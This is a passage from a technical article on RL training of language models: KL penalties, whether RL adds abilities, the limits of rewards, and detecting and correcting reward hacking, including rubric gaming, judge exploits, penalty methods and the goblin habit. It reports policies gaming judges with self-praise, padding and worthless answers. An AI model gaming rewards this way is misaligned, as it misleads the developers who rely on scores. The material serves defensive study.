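At β = 0.1, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000.

| β | Factor | Starting at 1 in 1,000 | Starting at 1 in 1,000,000 |
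|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 2.2% |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The middle row is easier to understand as a penalty. Always producing a behaviour that started with probability p requires a divergence of at least log(1/p) from the reference model. If p is one in a thousand, this minimum is 6.9, which gives a penalty of 0.69 points at β = 0.1, less than the one point that success earns. If p is one in a million, the penalty is 1.38 points, more than the reward, so the best policy rarely produces the behaviour.

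Since only the ratio of reward to β matters, a small bonus has little effect. If a developer adds a style bonus of 0.1 to other rewards that don't depend on the style, the factor at β = 0.1 is exp(1), or about 2.7. A habit with a frequency of one in a thousand then rises only to about one in 370, however long training lasts.

Real runs may fall well short of these rates, because when one sample in a thousand succeeds, only 1.6% of groups of 16 samples contain a success to learn from.

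Many recent recipes drop the penalty. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) sets β to zero, and *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) leaves the term out, "following recent work". Lee and colleagues' objective has no KL term either. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep a KL term with β = 0.005, but the factor is then exp(200), which rules out nothing in practice. Dropping the penalty removes this limit, but it also removes a safeguard against reward hacking. It doesn't help with a behaviour that the policy never samples.

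### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. One way to test this is to give the model many tries at each question, before and after training, and count a question as solved if any try succeeds.

Wu and colleagues did this for several pairs of models, with up to 8,192 tries per mathematics question. The table shows the results for ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model trained with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time, and the model it started from. The other questions cover facts, science, logic, language and programming.

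| Solved at least once | Mathematics | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after training | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only after training | 9 | 39 |
| Only before training | 62 | 113 |
| Neither | 127 | 666 |

After training, the model solved 48 questions it hadn't solved before, but failed 175 that it had. Chance affects which rare successes turn up, but it should produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't easily explain the difference. Lucky guesses may explain part of it, because most of the checks look only at the final answer. A model whose answers vary more has more chances to hit the right one by accident, and Wu and colleagues found that answers became less varied after training.

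Most people ask a question once, and the trained model was far better on a single try. It succeeded at generating palindromes 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the starting model. But the starting model succeeded on every palindrome task within 128 tries, so it already had the ability. On a puzzle about colouring a graph with 20 points, the starting model scored 0% with one try and 90% with 4,096. Testing with only one try would have suggested that training had created the ability. On a few tasks, the trained model still led at the largest number of tries.

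The formula for the best policy doesn't explain the losses, because it multiplies the probability of every correct response to a question by the same factor, so none of them becomes rarer. Real training works from samples, however, and *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows how sampling can concentrate the policy on one answer. A continuation that is already common appears in more rollouts, so training reinforces it more often. In the paper's toy problem, a policy makes three choices from four options, and six of the possible sequences earn the reward. After GRPO training, the policy produced only one of the six. A bonus for randomness restored all six, but more than half of the responses were then wrong.

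Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data set in two ways, once with supervised training on examples and once with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that is a variant of GRPO. On the Minerva mathematics test, the DAPO model scored 41% with one try, compared with 36% for the supervised model. With 256 tries, the DAPO model solved 55% of the questions, down from 63% before training, while the supervised model solved 67%. A developer who needs a model to do something new may therefore do better to start with examples.

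The evidence on following instructions points the same way but is more limited. Before training two models on constraints, *VERIF* measured how often each passed IFEval prompts in one try and in 64. The rate was more than 20% higher with 64. Training then raised both models' single-try scores by about 16 points. We would expect gains of that size if training mostly taught the models to pass reliably on prompts they already passed occasionally. But *VERIF* did not repeat the 64-try test after training, so its results can't show whether the models also gained or lost prompts they could pass within 64 tries.

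Ye and colleagues report a result that seems to show the opposite. They tracked 3,795 mathematics problems that a model had failed to solve in its first eight tries. By the end of training, the model had solved about 65% of them at least once.

That figure accumulates over the whole run, so part of it reflects extra tries rather than learning. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try has an 85% chance of failing eight times in a row. With another 48 tries and no learning, it would have a 62% chance of solving the problem at least once. But the average success rate on these problems, also measured over the whole run, reached about 49%. Repeated tries at 2% would not produce that rate, so the model must have become much better at many of the problems.

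That study also used an unusual reward, based on how many rollouts in the group gave the same answer rather than on a known solution, so a group of entirely wrong answers could still produce different rewards and change the model. The result shows that a model can still learn to solve a problem it has failed eight times. However, the starting model may already have been able to produce the successes, since Wu and colleagues found some that took thousands of tries.

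Except for the *VERIF* pilot, this evidence comes from mathematics, programming, puzzles and factual questions. None of the studies tested tone, humour or an author's manner. Many stylistic habits are probably easier to reach than a proof, since a semicolon or a cheerful opening takes only a few tokens and both are common in ordinary text. A pun that has to fit a particular conversation may be harder to reach, like the solution to a difficult problem. The loss of alternatives is also a bigger concern for style, because one correct answer is enough in mathematics but users want more than one joke.

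### What a reward can express

Some goals are instead out of reach because no reward of the chosen kind describes them. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied rewards that depend only on the agent's current situation and action, not on how it got there. They considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of actions. For each, they proved that there are tasks no such reward can capture.

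One of their counterexamples has two situations and two possible actions in each. A policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two situations, and it doesn't matter which action goes where. Let a₁ and a₂ be the value of the two actions in the first situation, and b₁ and b₂ their value in the second. The totals are

- a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁ for the acceptable policies
- a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂ for the unacceptable ones

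Both lines add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, so the two acceptable policies can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks.

This obstacle largely disappears for a single response from a language model, because the current situation is the whole text so far. Suppose a letter should have one formal paragraph and one playful one, in either order. When the model reaches the second paragraph, the first is part of the situation, so the reward for a playful second paragraph can depend on whether the first was formal. The developer can also score the letter once it is finished. In principle, every complete response can have its own score, although it may be hard to find a program or judge that assigns the right one.

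The same obstacle arises when a goal covers separate conversations. Suppose a developer wants a semicolon in exactly one of two answers to two different users. Neither answer is in the model's context when it writes the other. If each answer is scored separately, the arithmetic is the same as in the counterexample.

The developer can get around this by deciding which answers should have a semicolon. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a reward can make any given policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same situation. To get a semicolon in one answer in ten, the developer could mark a tenth of the prompts, reward semicolons on those, and reward leaving them out on the rest. The policy must be able to recognise the marked prompts, for example by their subject. If the scoring program instead picked a random tenth of the responses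 to require semicolons after the policy had written them, avoiding semicolons would earn the reward 90% of the time, and the policy would learn never to use one.

### Asking for variety or a set frequency

Without such a mark, a score for each response alone can't ask for a semicolon in one answer in ten. Let q be the share of answers to a prompt that contain one, s the average reward with a semicolon, and n the average reward without. The overall average is

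q × s + (1 − q) × n

No choice of s and n makes 10% the best frequency. If s is larger than n, the average is highest when every answer has a semicolon. If n is larger, it is highest when no answer does. If they are equal, every frequency gives the same average.

A KL penalty is a partial exception, because it depends on the policy's probabilities as well as the response. If 2% of answers to a prompt contain a semicolon before training, a bonus of 0.17 at β = 0.1 would make 10% the optimal rate. But the same bonus would raise a starting rate of 20% to 58%, so each prompt would need its own bonus for a 10% rate, and the run would have to reach the optimum exactly.

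Minimum frequencies cause a similar problem. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can rank all policies by several objectives only if that reward is a weighted sum of the objectives. A single reward therefore can't represent the goal of writing as well as possible while using semicolons in at least 10% of answers. A gate such as a word limit is different because each response meets or breaks it on its own.

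Variety also has to be measured across several responses. Suppose a story could begin in four equally good ways, each worth one point. One policy uses all four equally often, and another uses one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Four stories contain an average of 2.7 different openings under the first policy and 1.1 under the second. Both policies average one point per story, so the reward does not stop training from drifting towards the second.

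A reward computed over a set of responses can distinguish these policies. It might count the different openings in a group, or give less credit to an opening that other rollouts share. VARL's discriminator has a similar effect on features that become too common. *Beyond the Sampled Token* lists other methods that adjust a response's advantage by its rarity, or that reward the chance of at least one success in several tries. It also notes a weakness of these methods: they choose among the responses the policy has sampled without directly encouraging new ones.

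The score for a set has to produce different advantages within it. If all 16 rollouts in a group receive the same score for their variety, every advantage is zero. One solution for the semicolon is to score each rollout according to the others:

- A rollout with a semicolon gets 0.1 minus the share of the other rollouts that have one.
- A rollout without a semicolon gets 0.

If four rollouts in a group of 16 have semicolons, each of those gets 0.1 − 3/15 = −0.1, and training makes semicolons rarer. If only one has a semicolon, it gets +0.1, and training makes them more common. Over many groups, the two effects balance when the rate is close to 10%. Dividing by the standard deviation would move that point to about 14%, because a group slightly above the target would then affect training as much as one far above it. If no rollout has a semicolon, all 16 get 0, so the policy still has to produce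 the first ones by itself.

The set of answers being compared also has to match the goal. If they all answer one prompt, the target is a semicolon in a tenth of them. Across a batch of prompts, the target is only a tenth overall, so a policy could meet it by using semicolons in every answer about law and in no others.

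## Finding and correcting reward hacking during training

Sampling before training can show whether the policy can reach a behaviour, but it gives only limited warning of the shortcuts the policy will learn during training. The practical sign of reward hacking is that the proxy reward keeps rising while a quality measure not used in training levels off or falls. To see this, a developer has to apply that measure to saved copies of the policy, called checkpoints, throughout the run.

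### When reward and quality separate

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring the answers against a rubric. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 prompts with rubrics written by doctors. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded these test answers. Sonnet is a stronger model, but it costs about 20 times as much, which made it too expensive to score every rollout.

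The training judge's score and the stronger judge's score both rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The training reward showed no sign of a problem, averaging 98% over the last 200 steps of the medical run.

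A large gap between two judges' scores is weak evidence of reward hacking, because one judge may simply be more lenient. If the training judge always gave 30 points too many, its curve would run 30 points above the other judge's, and the two would still rise and fall together. However, a bias that grows as the policy's style changes could make one curve rise while the other falls, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to the science questions ran to the maximum length.

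### Why the second judge needs different tastes

If the training judge and the judge used to check it favour the same features, both scores rise and the hacking stays hidden. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) therefore checked the training judge against three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of rubric criteria newly accepted by the training judge since the previous check that all three other models rejected.

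With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that contained only one of two things the criterion required.

Judges from different companies can still share a biased rubric. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, the three evaluating models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also wordier, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded things an answer should contain, and less than 9% covered errors and things to leave out. An independent measure therefore needs different criteria as well as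 a different judge. Mahmoud and colleagues also do not rule out that the judges in this study might share errors, since all of them were language models.

Measures that don't need a second judge detect fewer kinds of reward hacking. Counting known features, such as length, which preference models tend to favour, catches only the shortcuts a developer already suspects. The KL divergence can't show whether a change was an improvement, and Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that a policy can adopt a flattering tone with very little effect on the divergence.

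Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal based on the policy's own probabilities. They have the policy write ten answers with the rubric in the prompt, then compute how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it writes with the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the three-model panel's score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of training. A developer could use the signal to decide when to stop training, but not to detect a poor rubric.

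### Giving a judge a known flaw

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when hacking began, and a judge has many biases that could have caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which the flaw is known because the researchers put it there:

reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

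Qwen3.5-27B uses a rubric to assign the clean score, which ranges from 0 to 1. The bonus is 1 if another copy of the same model detects a chosen feature, and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with one feature at a time on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, for a total of eight runs. The clean score depends on a model's judgment, but it differed by only 0.095 on average from the scores two of the researchers gave a sample of responses by hand.

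The onset of hacking is the first step at which two conditions hold, after smoothing over five steps:

- The reward exceeds the clean score by at least 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 on average.
- The feature appears in at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the responses with a reward of 0.99 or more.

The 12 combinations of thresholds can give different onset steps, so Wang and colleagues use the most common one and report the earliest and latest as a range. Since the bonus is worth 0.5, an average difference of 0.10 means a fifth of the responses earn it. The definition therefore marks when the shortcut becomes common, which may not be when quality starts to fall.

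| Rewarded feature | Onset, instructions | Onset, health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 (115–161) | 91 (91–95) |
| Warm tone | No hacking | 68 (68–79) |
| Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 460 (460–466) |
| Fixed format | 301 (301–443) | No hacking |

Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the feature was rare in that kind of text, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy needed more time to find it.

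The damage depended on what the bonus rewarded. On IFBench, the model scored 33.3 after training on instructions without a bonus, 27.3 when the bonus rewarded words or format, and 23.7 when it rewarded self-praise. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. Training with a bonus for words or tone raised it only to 44.4 and 43.2, respectively, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

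A badly chosen second measure can lead developers to pick a hacked model. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising instruction model scored 10.5 and the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge shares the preferences that the self-praising model had learned to exploit.

### Which shortcut comes first

Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478, and Wang and colleagues link this to whether the feature already accompanied good answers. They measure the link with an odds ratio:

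odds ratio = odds of the feature among good responses / odds of the feature among poor responses

Suppose that, early in training, 20 of 100 good responses and 10 of 100 poor ones end with a friendly offer of further help. The odds of this feature are 20/80 (0.25) among the good responses and 10/90 (0.11) among the poor ones, so the odds ratio is 2.25. Training for good answers also makes a feature more common when its ratio is above 1, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus, and works against the feature when the ratio is below 1.

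| | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions: self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions: format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions: words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health: self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health: words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health: tone | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, runs with higher ratios had earlier onsets. But three runs would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and this would happen in both tasks one time in 36. None of the ratios is far above 1, so the clearest contrast is between self-praise, which went with poor answers, and everything else.

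Extra runs with different bonuses also weaken the pattern. With a bonus of 1, the rewarded words on health questions had an odds ratio of 0.87 and an onset at step 70, while the format on instructions had a higher ratio, 0.95, but a later onset, at step 262. The order was also reversed with a bonus of 0.3. The odds ratio may help compare shortcuts within one task, but it doesn't predict the onset by itself.

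A single run is also a weak basis for estimating when reward hacking begins. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming tasks and found that the onset varies substantially between runs of the same recipe. They therefore use smaller runs to predict a range of likely onsets, and their median prediction was off by 11.3%.

A larger study supports a simpler rule. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems in 36 main runs against seven judges that sometimes accepted worthless answers. For each kind of worthless answer, they calculated its exposure before training:

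exposure = responses per step × share that show the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that occurs in 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that occurs in 0.3% of responses and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 0.7, so the policy should exploit the first pattern sooner even though the second fools the judge more often. In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which was the judge's worst weakness in only six of those runs.

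All 12 runs were on hard problems. On such problems, a response that fools the judge is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so it gets a large advantage. The rule also fits the two CHERRL runs without hacking, where the rewarded feature was rare.

The evidence covers only one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Lyu and colleagues first had to train it to give the worthless answers because it almost never produced them by itself. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit to dominate, and another that the judge wrongly rewards more often can later replace it.

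### How fast a shortcut spreads

In five of the six hacked CHERRL runs, use of the shortcut grew by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the run with the fixed format. To find out why, Wang and colleagues told the untrained model to include each feature. It included the words in every attempt, the tone in 99% and self-praise in 95%, but the format in only 66%. They conclude that a policy exploits a shortcut more slowly when the shortcut is hard for it to produce.

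The size of the bonus made little difference to this speed. With bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1, the format took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of responses. However, hacking started earlier with a larger bonus. On health questions, hacking with certain words began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1. The explanation for the slow spread is based on one feature in one task, though, and the format may differ from the other features in ways besides difficulty.

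Developers have little time to react when a model learns an easy shortcut. With a bonus of 0.5, the share of responses to health questions that used the rewarded words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. A developer who checked every 20 steps, as Yang and colleagues did, could miss the whole rise between two checks.

### An agent that reads the training log

CHERRL can also test tools that look for hacking, because the onset of hacking is known. Wang and colleagues built a detection agent, a language model that can read saved rollouts, count patterns and run code. It receives the prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards, but not how much of each reward is clean score and how much is bonus. The agent compares early and late responses to guess what the shortcut is, counts how often it appears at steps in between, and then looks more closely at the steps where it spreads.

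| Detector | Total error in steps | Runs missed, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-Plus | 120 | 0 |
| General coding agent with the same model | 198 | 0 |
| General coding agent with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 0 |
| Monitor that judges 16 fixed steps separately | 217 in the 3 runs it detected | 3 |

The agent's average error was 20 steps. Most of the total error came from the format run, where the agent placed the onset at step 383 instead of 301, though step 383 is still within the wide range that different thresholds gave. One analysis cost about five cents. The fixed monitor did worse because many shortcuts look harmless in a single response and stand out only when one compares different stages of training.

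All six test runs contained hacking, so it is unclear how often the agent raises false alarms. The agent can also identify roughly when a shortcut began but describe it wrongly. In the run that rewarded a warm tone, it was only seven steps late but labelled the habit as padding with meta-commentary. A developer who based a penalty on that label might miss the habit.

An early version of the agent, which used a different model, made a mistake that a human auditor could also make. It correctly recognised hacking but dated it to step 631 instead of step 116, having compared little more than the first and last checkpoints.

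### Writing penalties while the policy trains

Finding a shortcut doesn't remove it. Some rewards, such as CALIF, include limits against a shortcut that their designers have already seen, but new shortcuts can appear at any point in a run. Dynalize, the method that Baldo and colleagues developed, looks for them during training and adds penalties to the score of a preference model:

1. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent rollouts, two for each of 16 prompts. It also receives their preference scores, a label that shows whether each advantage is positive or negative, and the current list of penalties.
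2. GLM 5.2 looks for a flaw in the responses that training is reinforcing, and describes it precisely enough for a judge to recognise it in a single response. The flaw has to appear for at least two prompts.
3. Another check rejects the proposal if an existing penalty already covers it, so that one flaw doesn't count twice. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
4. A smaller and faster judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every rollout against the whole list in one pass.
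5. Dynalize removes a penalty when none of the sampled rollouts triggers it any longer.

The reward is

reward = preference score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Suppose a counselling reply has a preference score of 1.6 but opens with filler and asks three questions at once. If it triggers two penalties, its reward falls to 0.6. A plainer reply with a score of 1.2 and no penalties now ranks first instead of second.

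The preference model's score still determines the ranking of replies that trigger the same number of penalties. Whenever rewards are summed, their weights have to suit the spread of the scores, so a developer would need to recheck the weight of 0.5 for each new preference model.

GLM 5.2 works in the background, so training doesn't wait for new penalties. The smaller judge does add to the cost of every rollout.

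### "Galactic" stories and "Okay" replies

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, writing short stories and replying to people in counselling conversations, each with and without Dynalize. They tested story writing on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, where a judge's ratings give a score from 0 to 100, and counselling on MindEval, a benchmark with simulated patients and a scale from 1 to 6.

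| | EQ-Bench: best | EQ-Bench: final | MindEval: best | MindEval: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 3.92 | 3.80 |

Over the last 50 steps, the preference model gave the stories from its own run an average score of 12.19 and those from the Dynalize run 10.93, even though the Dynalize stories did better on the benchmark.

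In the run without penalties, almost all the stories came to contain the word "galactic". None of the penalties in the Dynalize run mentions that word. The closest, added at step 40, applies to stories that raise the stakes to a cosmic scale, such as one about a sheep whose existence prevents the destruction of a continent. Other penalties cover villains who change sides after a short speech, endings that go on for paragraphs after the plot is over, and garbled text. Counting words or semicolons would miss most of these faults.

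Habits also spread to the model's reasoning, which the preference model never scored. The share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%, an increase that checking only the finished stories would have missed.

In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% in the run without penalties. It grew in the same way under Dynalize until a penalty covered it. On new conversations, more than 90% of replies from the run without penalties showed at least one of the 20 faults that Dynalize had listed, and replies averaged more than four faults each. Replies from the policy trained with Dynalize averaged fewer than two, but the comparison favours that policy because it was trained against those faults.

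Opening a reply with "Okay" is a fault only when it happens too often. The judge is given one reply at a time, so the penalty discourages every such opening, including those that fit. Removing penalties that are no longer triggered allows a habit to return, and Dynalize can then penalise it again. In the story run, Dynalize added a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and a revised version at step 45. Adding and removing penalties controls frequency less precisely than a reward that measures it across a group.

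### Whose judgement the penalties add

In these experiments, GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties during training and also judged both benchmarks. The penalties could therefore have trained the policy to produce text that GLM rates highly, which would raise its scores in the final test.

To check the counselling result, Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same conversations. Kimi-K3 gave final scores of 3.54 without penalties and 4.06 with them, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave 3.36 and 4.06. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on GLM as the judge. They report no such check for the stories, and no human readers compared them, so some of the 5.7-point difference on EQ-Bench may reflect GLM's preferences.

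CHERRL also depends on a judge, because it defines quality by its clean score. Neither method removes the need for a trusted judge. The judge in Dynalize has an easier task than the preference model, since it has to recognise a described fault rather than rate a whole story. But somebody still has to decide that the behaviour described is a fault, and several of the counselling penalties are open to dispute. One discourages questions that contain softening phrases such as "if you're up for it", which some patients might welcome.

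### Retraining the preference model

A more direct repair is to train the preference model not to reward known faults. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs from the counselling rollouts. In each pair, the better reply triggered no penalty and had a high preference score, while the worse one triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples and trained a new preference model.

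Reward hacking returned, with MindEval scores rising and then falling while the new model's scores kept rising. Most of the faults Dynalize found in this run were new, including replies cut to a single word, such as "Night," where earlier replies had been padded. Some earlier faults, such as asking several questions at once, came back despite the retraining.

The old preference model correctly predicted 78.48% of held-out human choices, and the new one 78.61%. As in *Writing-Zero*, accuracy on recorded choices did not show what the policy would exploit.

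Longer conversations didn't prevent hacking either. Baldo and colleagues had the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient, so the preference model could see earlier replies and might react to repetition. MindEval scores still rose and then fell. Dynalize kept the scores higher both in these conversations and with the retrained preference model.

### Stopping early and varying the rubric

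The easiest correction is to keep the best checkpoint instead of the last. In the story run without penalties, this would have raised the EQ-Bench score from 54.8 to 58.9, most of the way to Dynalize's final score of 60.5. Dynalize's best checkpoint scored 62.1, so the penalties raised the peak score and did not just delay the decline.

When the reward comes from a rubric, the developer can also vary the criteria during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. They scored all rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy list may satisfy the criterion "well-organized", but it gets no reward for doing so when that criterion is left out.

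Leaving out half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The best checkpoint's score rose less, from 31.2% to 31.5% on medical questions and from 67.5% to 69.8% on science questions. Dropout therefore mainly slowed the decline, and a developer who stopped training at the right time would gain little from it on the medical task. Leaving out 60% of the criteria was worse than leaving out none.

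Rubrics often state the same requirement twice, which weakens the method. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being left out, two near-identical criteria are both left out only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results when they grouped similar criteria and left them out together.

### A checklist for a training run

These studies suggest the following order of work:

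1. Before training, collect a few thousand responses from the starting policy and look for cheap tricks. For each one, multiply how often it occurs by how often the judge rewards it, and fix the trick with the highest product first. Expect others to follow. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first exploited pattern in two of their runs, the next exploit came only 10 or 20 steps later.
2. Repair the rubric before training too, as *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes. Check that it penalises errors and irrelevant material as well as rewarding things that are present.
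3. Choose a second measure that uses a different judge and doesn't use the training rubric. Have people rate a small sample, because language models may share tastes.
4. Save checkpoints often and apply the second measure to them on prompts outside the training set. Simple counts of common words and openings are cheap enough to run at every step.
5. Compare the direction of the two curves rather than the distance between them. If the reward rises while the second measure falls over several checks, pause the run.
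6. Read high-scoring responses from the beginning, middle and end of the run, including any reasoning. Name the habit that has spread, count it at the steps in between, and find where it begins to rise.
7. Return to the best checkpoint according to the second measure. If it is good enough, stop there.
8. Otherwise, resume from that checkpoint with a penalty for the habit or with varying rubric criteria. Test any new penalty on good human responses first, to see whether it would punish them as well.
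9. Keep checking after the correction, since the policy may find another shortcut. For the final evaluation, use a judge that neither supplied the reward nor proposed the penalties, along with human readers.

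## When a rewarded habit spreads beyond its intended setting

"Galactic" and "Okay" became more common in the same kinds of text that the reward had scored. A habit can also spread to conversations that the reward never covered, where nobody may be looking for it. In the best-documented case, ChatGPT began to mention goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit came from a reward for a playful personality that users could select.

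### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

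A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that the creatures were especially common in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This personality came from a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's messages. The prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to undercut pretension with playful language.

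Replies with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of other replies. If ChatGPT had picked up the word from an internet trend, the mentions would probably have been spread more evenly. But a model told to be playful might mention goblins without being rewarded for it, so OpenAI still had to find out whether training had encouraged the word.

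### The audit

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning. The audit works as follows:

1. Take the outputs that the model produced for one task during training, with the scores they received.
2. Separate the outputs that contain "goblin" or "gremlin" from those that don't.
3. For each reward signal, check which set scores higher. If the set with the creature words does, the uplift is positive.
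4. Repeat this for other tasks and datasets, and look for a reward signal that keeps favouring the creature words.

The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out from the other signals. Its uplift was positive in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

Comparing outputs for the same task keeps differences between tasks from being mistaken for a reward for the word "goblin". Questions about fantasy games might lead to both more goblins and higher playfulness scores, whatever words the answers used. An average over all tasks would then make "goblin" look rewarded even if the reward ignored it. Suppose a GRPO group contains eight explanations of a software bug. The two that mention goblins score 0.8 and 0.7, and the other six score 0.6 each. The uplift, which is the difference between the two average scores, is 0.15. The group's mean is about 0.64, so both goblin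 rollouts have a positive advantage.

The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets and doesn't measure the size of the uplift. The comparison also can't separate the word's effect from that of the writing around it, because responses with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. Training would reinforce the word in either case. To isolate the word's effect, a developer could replace "goblin" with a plainer word in the same response and score it again.

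### Measuring the spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the reward did not directly explain the third of mentions that came from other conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions increased in responses with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it.

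Equal relative growth can still leave a large difference in frequency. If the share of responses with a goblin grew from 1% to 4% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.04% without it, both would have quadrupled. Training could produce this pattern by raising the model's general tendency to choose the word. A language model scores every possible next token and uses exponentials to turn the scores into probabilities, so adding the same amount to a rare word's score in every context multiplies its probability by about the same factor everywhere.

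OpenAI concludes that the evidence suggests the habit spread from the Nerdy training. A stricter test would be to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward, to check whether another part of the process was making goblins more common.

### Shared parameters and reused text

The habit could have spread beyond the Nerdy setting in two ways. The first is through shared parameters. The same network answers with and without the Nerdy prompt, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely in one setting can also make it more likely in the other.

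A rewarded habit can also spread through training data, because developers often use a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If some rewarded outputs mention goblins, fine-tuning on them teaches the model to use the word directly, even without a reward. The model then uses the word more often, so later collections of its outputs contain more examples of it.

The comparison with and without the prompt supports the first route, because mentions rose where the reward did not apply. For the second route, OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search shows that the habit had entered the training data, but not how much those examples strengthened it. Measuring that would require training one model with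 the examples and another without them.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the first route separately in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned small models on responses that all mentioned a goblin, using the same system prompt for every example, and then tested the models with other prompts. They did not feed the trained models' outputs back into training, so any spread had to come from shared parameters.

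| Training | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" (Qwen3-4B) | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| More distant prompts (average of three) | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| The same three, after goblin training with no system prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

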